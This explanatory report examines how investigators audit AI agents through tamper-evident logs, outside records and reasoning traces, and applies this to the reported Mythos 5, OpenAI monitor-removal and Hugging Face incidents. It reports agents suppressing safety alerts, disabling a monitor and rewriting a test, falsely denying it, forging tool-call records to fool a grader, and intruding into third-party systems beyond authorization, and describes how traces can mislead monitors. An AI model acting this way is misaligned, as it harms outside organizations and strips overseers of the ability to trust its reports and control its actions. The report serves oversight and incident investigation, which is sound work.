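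Cryptography can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both approved by a person. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log, its hashes and its signatures are identical in both histories, so an auditor who has only the log can't conclude that a person approved every email. An outside witness doesn't help, because it would hold the same hash in both cases.

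Careful reading is a poor substitute for a log built to show changes. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and had three people read each altered log. At least two of the three readers recognized the alteration in 37% of the logs. Of the three AI models tested, the one best at telling altered logs from unaltered ones recognized about half of the altered logs.

### Recording outside the agent's reach

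If the program that acts also keeps the only record of its actions, auditors have nothing to compare that record with. Dai and colleagues inspected 16 agent frameworks, using one AI model to read the code and another to check its findings. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the framework itself.

An operator can avoid the problem by recording events at a point that the agent has to pass through but can't alter, and by having someone compare the log with records kept by the services the agent used. An event that appears only in the services' records suggests an omission from the log, and one that appears only in the log may be an invention.

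Dai and colleagues built such a system. A harness has to send requests to a model and run programs, so they recorded both from outside the harness. A relay stored every message between the harness and the model, and another component logged each program that started and each file that changed. The harness had no permission to write to this record, and in the strictest test its only network connection was through the relay.

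Comparison with the outside record exposed all 28 false logs that had passed the hash-chain check. The researchers then finalized their comparison rules, ran three harnesses with a model they had not used before, and altered 66 of the resulting logs. The comparison found 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms concerned a run's last tool result, which never goes back to the model. After the researchers extended the exceptions, only one false alarm remained.

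Recording at two points was useful when a harness deceived the model as well. In one experiment, the researchers changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the stored messages contained the false result. But the operating system had recorded the test program's failure code, which contradicted the log in all 11 runs in which the test failed.

An operator who controls the outside record could falsify it too. The record can be checked against the model provider's copies. When Dai and colleagues obtained these for 708 model calls, every one was identical to their own. Under OpenAI's default settings, such copies may disappear after about 30 days, so an investigator has to request them quickly. The experiments covered only five coding harnesses, on tasks of at most seven minutes. The outside record could not be used to verify the prompts that the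 harness had written, and for the last tool result of a run it contained only the program's success or failure code.

For an agent that sends email, the natural outside record is the log of the mail gateway, the server that all outgoing messages pass through. Zhao gives an invented example of a company that says a person approves every external email. Zhao makes this policy precise by requiring approval of the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends anything. An authorization server that the agent does not control issues the approvals.

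For one email, the authorization server logs the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logs the sending at 10:02:14, and the gateway logs the delivery a second later. The gateway computes a hash of the attachment, which matches the hash the employee approved. The records from the three separate systems match, so the auditor can accept that this email followed the policy.

For a second email, the agent's chat window recorded that an employee had clicked "confirm", but the authorization server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the company's claim. The employee may well have meant to approve it, but the record of the click comes from the agent's own software, so it does not satisfy the policy.

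For a third, the server's log for that hour was lost during a move to new storage. Zhao argues that the auditor should report that the question can't be decided, because a missing record of approval is not evidence that nobody approved. Losing the log is a separate failing.

Finally, the gateway lists four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists three, even though all its hashes and signatures are in order. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. To find out which happened, the auditor would need a gateway log that identifies the program that sent each message as well as the account.

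## Does a reasoning trace show why an agent acted?

The mail gateway's log can show that an agent sent a fourth email without approval, but not why. The agent may have misread its instructions, followed an order planted in the customer's file, or decided to ignore the approval rule. Each would leave the same log entry. To tell them apart, an investigator will probably turn to what the model wrote about its own work, which can exist in up to three versions.

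### Three accounts of one action

The model writes its reasoning trace during the run, before it calls a tool. Some providers show only a summary of it. After an incident, an investigator can also add a question such as "Why did you send this?" to the transcript and have the model answer it.

| Account | How it arises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model writes it while working | It may omit or misstate what produced the action |
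| Provider's summary | A second model condenses the trace | It may also drop something the trace contained |
| Later explanation | The model answers a question about its conduct | The wording of the question can change the answer |

An explanation written after the run is the weakest record. A model retains nothing from a run except the text in its input, so it explains an action by reading the transcript and writing a plausible account, much as a different model could. If the harness has removed the old reasoning, the model can base its account only on its past actions.

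If a summary doesn't mention the approval rule, an investigator can't tell whether the agent never considered the rule or the second model left it out.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the model's answer or action. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes it as a match between the written steps and the mechanisms inside the model. Those mechanisms are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour.

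Monitorability is the degree to which a reader can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its trace and actions. It depends on the reader as well as the model, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes, so one reader may find evidence in a trace that another misses.

Suppose a planted instruction causes the agent to attach a private document, but the model writes, "The customer wants the full history, so I'll attach the complaint file." The trace is unfaithful because it gives the wrong cause. It is still useful for monitoring, because anyone who reads it in time can see that a private file is about to go out. A trace can also contain only true sentences but omit the planted instruction, so someone looking for that kind of attack will find nothing. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research on models that appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors.

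A monitorable agent is enough for a company that only wants to stop the email, but an investigator who has to divide the blame among the employee, the operator and the outsider who planted the instruction also needs a faithful trace.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* presents the company's tests for monitorability. Some change the model's input and check whether the trace reveals the effect. Others check whether a reader can work out how the model reached its result, or predict some property of the result. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that monitors that read traces did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor.

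### Planting a hint

Much of the evidence on faithfulness comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say C. They then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model now answers B, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check the trace for an acknowledgement that the model used the hint. They leave out questions on which the answer didn't change, because the hint had no visible influence on them. Suppose the hint changes the answer to B on 40 questions out of 100, and 10 of those 40 traces contain the acknowledgement. The model's score is then 10/40, or 25%.

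In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. One type of hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system and found the answer there, which is closer to the misconduct an auditor would look for. Claude acknowledged this hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

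Companies have long since replaced both models, and newer results vary more. *Lie to Me* repeated the test in March 2026 on open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their final answers. They were different models, so the higher figure doesn't show that traces in general have become more faithful. However, an operator that stored only the final answers would lose most of the acknowledgements.

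The result also depends on where and how researchers deliver the hint, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) indicates. An agent can encounter a hint in the user's request, a retrieved file or a tool's output. A score from exam questions may therefore poorly predict how often an agent would acknowledge an instruction planted in a customer's file.

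The test has weaknesses. A model may change its answer by chance, in which case the hint had no influence to acknowledge. A trace can also mention a hint but misstate how much it affected the answer.

Researchers have also found unfaithful traces without planting anything in the prompt. One method is to ask two questions that can't both be answered "yes", such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. A model that answers yes to both, with a different argument each time, has probably fitted at least one argument to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models trained to reason at length did better on these tests but were not entirely faithful.

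### Reasoning the model has to write down

The hint experiments may understate how useful traces are. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, so for a longer calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Using a hint that a professor favours B takes hardly any computation, so the model can do it without writing about it. If the hint were a puzzle that took twenty steps to solve, the model would probably have to work through it in the trace, where a reader could see it.

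METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in 2025 by giving models clues to questions they could not feasibly answer otherwise. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. METR argued that traces could be highly informative even if they were unfaithful by the standard of the hint experiments. In 2026, Dhoot reported a similar pattern in eleven models. They readily followed simple hints, even incorrect ones, but wrote out their reasoning when a hint required calculation.

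There are exceptions. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. It distinguishes three levels of necessity, based on how much the model depended on its trace to reach the answer, and reports monitoring failures at all three.

METR's argument also applies better to plans than to motives. An agent that breaks into a system over several hours has to work out many steps, and most of them will probably appear in its trace, but it doesn't need to write down why it considers the break-in acceptable. In the email case, finding a private document and attaching it takes little planning, so even the steps might not appear in the trace.

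### Are traces becoming less informative?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, found in December 2026 that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

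METR's argument applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing, so it covers fewer tasks as models solve harder problems without written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for previously tested models.

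AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their traces when explicitly told to, although they struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. The results don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without such instructions.

OpenAI noticed a similar change in its own tests of Astra. The model's traces contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour and were more often empty or nearly empty, according to the technology news site The Stack. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A newer model may therefore misbehave less often but leave weaker evidence when it does.

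Developers may be able to reverse some of this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that substantially restored monitorability in models deliberately made harder to monitor. The method also helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models on three benchmarks. But a model that has learned to mention more possible influences may also mention some that had no effect. Such a trace would be more useful to a monitor looking for warning signs than to an investigator who needs the true cause.

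### How Anthropic revised its account of an intrusion

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first account was *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, the model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

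In its trace, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this description and attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. In September, it withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had said.

Anthropic first tested whether the model could recognize evidence that a system was real. It showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the result came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly judged a result to be real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

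The researchers also added signs that the internet was real to the transcript, shortly before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and let the model continue from there. The share of new traces that acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without the edit. If the belief in a simulation had been the main reason for acting, weakening it should have made the model act less often. The belief had some influence, because the model abandoned its original route when the transcript stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

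Two other models produced different results. An unreleased research model had stopped its attack after recognizing a real company's name. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the runs. It stopped every time if they started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never if the statement described a simulation. In this case the text of the trace strongly affected the model's actions, although the researchers had written that text themselves.

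Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. In replays, it accessed the company's system 69% of the time. That rate hardly changed when a registration record made the company look more genuine. It fell to 23% when a banner forbade access, and the remaining access was mostly to read data. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. These results fit what the model had written, since its actions depended on whether it had permission rather than on whether the company was real.

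An investigator who had read only the three traces could not have known which of the stated reasons to trust. But such experiments require the complete input at each step and the same version of the model. Drug laboratories have to keep software that can open old data files, and old transcripts may likewise become much harder to investigate if an AI provider retires the model without preserving it.

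Anthropic also asked the models about their conduct. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it had authorization. When the researchers asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question included a promise that the operators would not read the reply. When Mythos 5 admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

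These answers can reveal contradictions, but a model that concedes something after a pointed question may be reacting to the question as much as reporting its earlier reasoning. The models were also answering from an interrupted copy of the run, so they might have answered differently in the original.

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into sentences. The tool detected signs of a real environment in 44 of the 234 actions whose traces mentioned a simulation. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak support for its view that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. Although traces misled the company in July, it still trusts traces and follow-up answers more than the other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

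Reasoning traces can also mislead automated monitors. A monitor given both the Mythos 5 trace and the actions flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the trace's references to a simulation led it to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them. In the research model's case, though, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused.

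Anthropic has an interest in how the public judges its models. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check the analysis, and given METR access to investigate independently.

### An agent that denied what it had done

The two OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring in October 2026 misled the people they were working for in different accounts of what they had done (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

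The first agent concluded that its instruction not to send messages didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and a sub-agent working under it agreed. The first agent then had the alerts suppressed anyway. It told the researcher only that no messages had been sent, and didn't mention the suppressed alerts.

The second agent had instructions never to disable the monitor. It passed the work to another agent with a looser version of that instruction, and both read the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. The change also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. The second agent reported that the work was finished without mentioning any of this. It made its false denial when the user asked directly about the monitor.

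The changed program proves that the denial was false, but it doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive. The agent may have been confused, because a second agent had done part of the work and a harness can drop earlier material from a model's input. An investigator would need the input the agent had when it answered and any reasoning it wrote just before. If both showed that the agent had just read about the removal, deception would be a more likely explanation than confusion.

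According to ABC News, both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. This makes it less likely that they simply overlooked them, but it doesn't establish their motive. OpenAI is trying to find out whether its models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. Zorz reports that the company plans to replay the runs from the same point, build matched tests and examine the models' internal activity, much as Anthropic did.

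### A reason that nobody else can confirm

Drug makers also have to rely on explanations from the people under scrutiny. Europe's draft Annex 11, for example, would make users enter a reason for a change. Under that rule, the analyst at Able Laboratories who kept changing a sample's weight could have entered "transcription error" every time.

Even that false answer would have been useful, because a reviewer could have compared it with the reading from the balance or asked why one weight needed so many corrections. An investigator can test an agent's stated reason in the same way. If the model writes that the employee approved an attachment, the investigator can look for a matching record on the authorization server. But no outside record can confirm or refute a statement that the model thought the customer would want the file.

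A model may give a wrong reason for its action without hiding anything, whereas an analyst who enters a false reason usually knows the real one. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

A trace does have one advantage over the field on a form. The analyst fills in the form for a reviewer, usually after deciding what to change. A model writes its trace before it acts, and the text can influence the action, as the experiment with the research model showed. This advantage could shrink if developers trained models to produce traces that please reviewers. Analysts punished for candid entries would soon learn to type "error", and *Learning to Be Monitored* cites evidence that models trained against a monitor of their traces can likewise learn to conceal cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several organizations,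 warned that monitorability may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

### What admissions and silence are worth

An admission in a trace is usually much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose an investigator puts the chance that the agent knowingly broke a rule at 50% before reading the trace. Suppose also that a model that knowingly breaks a rule admits it in 25% of runs, and that a model that doesn't knowingly break one writes a false admission in 1%. An admission would then raise the investigator's estimate to about 96%, while the absence of one would lower it only to about 43%.

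Out of 200 such runs, 100 would involve a violation. The investigator could expect 25 true admissions and one false one, so an admission raises the probability of a violation from 50% to 25/26, or 96%. The other 174 traces would contain no admission, and 75 of them would come from runs with a violation, so a trace without one lowers the probability only to 43%.

The table repeats the calculation with the other average rates from the hint experiments.

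| Violations the model acknowledges | Probability of a violation after an admission | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 96% | 43% |
| 39% | 98% | 38% |
| 87.5% | 99% | 11% |

The value of silence as evidence varies far more from row to row than the value of an admission, which hardly changes. An investigator would need to know how often the same model acknowledges the same kind of violation before treating silence as evidence of innocence. A rate from an older model or an easier task could be badly wrong, especially if newer models can do more without writing it down. Silence is stronger evidence when the violation would have required long and difficult reasoning, and it is almost no evidence when the trace is empty.

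An admission is stronger evidence when false admissions are rare. The hint experiments measure how often models leave out acknowledgements, not how often they make them up, so the 1% rate of false admissions in this example is a guess. If the rate were 10%, an admission from the model in the first row would raise the probability to 71% instead of 96%. Investigators can assume that few people would invent something that damages them, but a model has no job or liberty to lose, so they have to test how often it makes false admissions.

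An investigator also has to check that the model produced all the words in the trace, since a harness that is faulty or built to deceive can add a sentence the model never wrote. Even a genuine trace may describe a plan the agent then dropped. If a model writes "I could skip the approval" and then requests approval, the tool log will show that no violation followed.

Statements that excuse the agent need more support than admissions do. During its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package in the real repository would be an attack on the software supply chain and "not okay". It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated and carried on. The admission is good evidence that the model could recognize the act as wrong. Believing the internet was simulated would have excused the act, but Anthropic had to run experiments to learn that the model's behaviour depended little on that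 belief.

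## What could investigators establish in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

Anthropic could check Mythos 5's stated reasons by running the model again. After another incident that July, investigators had to account for more than a thousand agents and could not run the model behind most of them. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal server that supplied software packages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for ways to cheat.

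### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They planned one two-day visit at the end of July, but the data were so incomplete that they returned twice in August, for six days in all.

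The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and all 1.2 million entries that agents had posted on the main board. Agents had split large files across hundreds or thousands of entries, so the entries amounted to just over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

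The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could not replay the runs that used that model.

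### Were the transcripts complete?

OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Someone with only those transcripts could not have known how much was missing. Investigators could check for missing transcripts against the message board because the package server had stored it separately. For every message on the board, some transcript should contain the action that posted it.

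During the second visit, the investigators drew a random sample of 100 messages, 15 of which were about the attack. They found the writers of only three of those 15 in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for missed matches, OpenAI estimated that the selected transcripts covered only roughly 30% of the activity, although they had looked highly relevant.

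For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the board's address and found 1,196. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and had an AI agent search for the source of each. It found the exact action behind 93. For six more, it found the agent but not the action, in some cases because the transcript ended hours before the message appeared. It could not trace the last one.

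Wijk and colleagues conclude from this that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of it because many are incomplete. With a sample of only 100, a result of 93 is compatible with a true share from about 86% to 97%.

The test covers only the main board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages that agents sent through the package server, but some agents also exchanged files through outside services. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both the sample and the transcripts.

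The board could also have been altered. Agents gained administrator access to the package server on 13 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw no attempt succeed. They thought it unlikely that anyone had materially changed the board, though they could not rule it out. OpenAI could have removed this doubt by copying each message, as it arrived, to storage the agents could not reach.

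### Missing times, gaps and false results

OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which an audit trail under Part 11 would include. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to recover the missing timestamps. The investigators looked for places in the transcripts where an agent had happened to see the time, such as in a server's reply, and estimated the other times from those.

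The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test is a poor measure of accuracy in long stretches without any. Such errors can put events in the wrong order. One agent seemed to have falsified a record before the message board existed. They think this is wrong, but can't tell whether the estimated time was far off, the transcript was out of order, or the event was not falsification.

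The gaps arose partly because an agent's container sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent history from both its transcript and its memory. Its messages stayed on the board, so the board was better evidence for the lost period than the transcript. One agent found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

Other defects were deliberate. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain false records of tool calls, in which the command or the result differs from what really happened. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated grader would check their transcripts to see whether they had solved the task in the intended way, so they wanted to be able to fake a legitimate solution. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader.

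All the false records the investigators found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed one word and apparently printed another. Many agents tried to remove or rewrite earlier entries, apparently without success. Subtler falsification could have escaped notice, but the investigators would then have expected to find some cases that were less crude than these tests and still detectable.

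Tool results are usually trusted more than a model's reasoning because they come from outside the model. These records undermine that assumption. In these runs the agent could control both, and a hash chain would not have revealed this. The reasoning was sometimes more accurate than the tool results. After one false result, the agent wrote excitedly in its reasoning that the real output had not appeared. A search for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the grader found none.

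The investigators' first scan for deception missed the false records, and they learned of them only on their third visit. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would probably have treated every tool result as genuine.

### What the reasoning traces added

The message board showed how the attack spread, but many messages were too terse to understand without the writer's reasoning. The traces helped most with motive. They suggest that more agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about or access the scoring system than to steal the answers to their tasks. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It found that 97 mentioned getting information about the scoring system or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other runs. The analyst judged the scoring system to be the main motive for about 60 of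 the agents and solutions or other runs for about 30.

Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels closely, but the agents' conduct supports them. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face two days later, which would have made little sense if they had wanted only the answers.

The traces also show that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Hugging Face's server logs could not reveal what the agents knew, even if they recorded every command in the intrusion. The statements are good evidence of what the agents recognized because they are admissions and appear in the reasoning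 of several agents. It is less certain that the stated motives drove the attack, because nobody outside OpenAI could test them on the model.

In one case, investigators can compare the trace with the agent's later behaviour. An agent with access to someone else's email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for permission. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access. The first agent agreed and reasoned that it should not send the email. Both agents stayed in a group that was breaking into a company, and ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did.

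A search found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them did. Some decided it was not their task, while others saw no way to report the problem and did not look for one.

The traces contained little about deceiving people, but that is weak evidence that the agents were honest. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it "isolated diagnostics", which was misleading regardless of what the agent wrote in its reasoning.

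### AI analysts and their mistakes

A single transcript could run to many millions of tokens, so the investigators could read only selected parts. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search, classify and summarize the rest, using free credits from OpenAI worth about $400,000. The model produced well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check.

Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for false tool calls missed the agent that had started the message board, although that agent had also falsified a result. The investigators merged attempts to alter transcripts and attempts to trick the scoring system directly into one category because an AI classifier was so poor at telling them apart.

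The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In the case of the "isolated diagnostics", the first analyst did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Those agents were intruders too, so a human investigator would be unlikely to treat their approval as an excuse.

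GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch an analyst lying, but they acknowledge that they might not have noticed, and that reading about agents helping each other could have encouraged an analyst to cover for those agents. They think a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human team could have covered the same material in six days.

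The errors affect some findings more than others. OpenAI repeated the test that exposed the incomplete transcripts and reached a similar answer. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends much more on the analysts' judgement, since an overly charitable reader would miss such attempts.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI was under pressure to explain itself before the outside investigation began. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI in a post on 25 July to release the details for others in the industry to study. Four days later, OpenAI agreed terms with the investigators.

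OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions on the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the test. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards had worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated and responded.

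OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. It withheld details of how the internal model had been trained and used and how often containers reset. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, supplied the evidence and edited the result, even though it was the company under investigation. The outside team did not have the freedom that FDA inspectors had at Intas, where they found the torn records partly because they could look inside a rubbish truck that nobody had offered to show them. The team's main protection was a statement on the report's first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.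 Readers can therefore see where something important is missing, but they have to trust the investigators' judgement of what counts as important.

Wijk and colleagues respond to this concern in a footnote. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They admit that these considerations influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits, and they praise OpenAI for sharing more data when asked.

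The history of the investigation partly supports the investigators. In early August they asked for a broader set of transcripts, but OpenAI chose to proceed without it because assembling the data would take too long. In their second draft, the investigators wrote that they had probably seen only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed this and supplied the larger set within days. The prospect of that statement being published may have helped the investigators get the rest. It would have less effect on a company that cared less about its reputation or could redact the statement.

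### OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own accounts

OpenAI published its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, the same day as the outside report. The outside investigators' work had informed OpenAI's report, but they had not seen it beforehand. The two reports agree closely on the main steps of the attack.

| Event (times in UTC) | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
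|---|---|---|
| An agent founds the main message board | 8 July, about 23:00 | 8 July, 16:01 |
| An agent finds and shares Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

The seven-hour difference in the first row probably comes from different definitions of a message. According to Wijk and colleagues, the founding agent discovered that it could create entries on the server, then posted a request for help seven hours later. OpenAI may have dated the board from the first entry. The agreement in the other rows is reassuring, but it is not fully independent because the investigators used the companies' timelines for some technical details.

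Hugging Face, the target of the attack, contributed its own evidence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not identify whose it was. The company published a technical timeline on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, that timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 7,677 of them on 11 July. Traffic on the agents' message board peaked on the same day. The match matters because Hugging Face compiled its count outside OpenAI's control and a month before the investigators published theirs.

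On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. The software developer Simon Willison, who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's conference talk on the incident, points out that this exchange was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

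The accounts differ on some details. OpenAI counts 14 exposed credentials, while the outside investigators mention two. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions, while the investigators give more weight to the agents' interest in the scoring system. The summary is closer to the investigators' view, since it says that beliefs about the grader led agents to keep attacking Hugging Face after they had the correct answers.

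The two reports disagree more importantly about the false tool calls. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The outside investigators found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors used a different log, but then the investigators were working from the less reliable record. Someone would have to compare the two logs to settle this, and neither report describes such a comparison.

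The accounts also do not explain why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but OpenAI's table of events does not list the stoppage. It happened a week before OpenAI says it detected the activity, so if a person stopped the agents, the record should show who did and what that person knew at the time.

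OpenAI's report covers a much longer period and reveals several missed warnings. Agents had been using the package server to leave each other messages since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, staff followed a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After the server failed on 4 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and it acknowledges that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

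People made these decisions, which the terms of the outside investigation excluded. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but its report does not name the staff who let the test continue on 27 June or reproduce what they wrote at the time. The public can read an agent's reasons for joining the attack in the agent's own words, but has only OpenAI's later account of why staff kept the agents running.

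## Who reads the records, and how much must be read?

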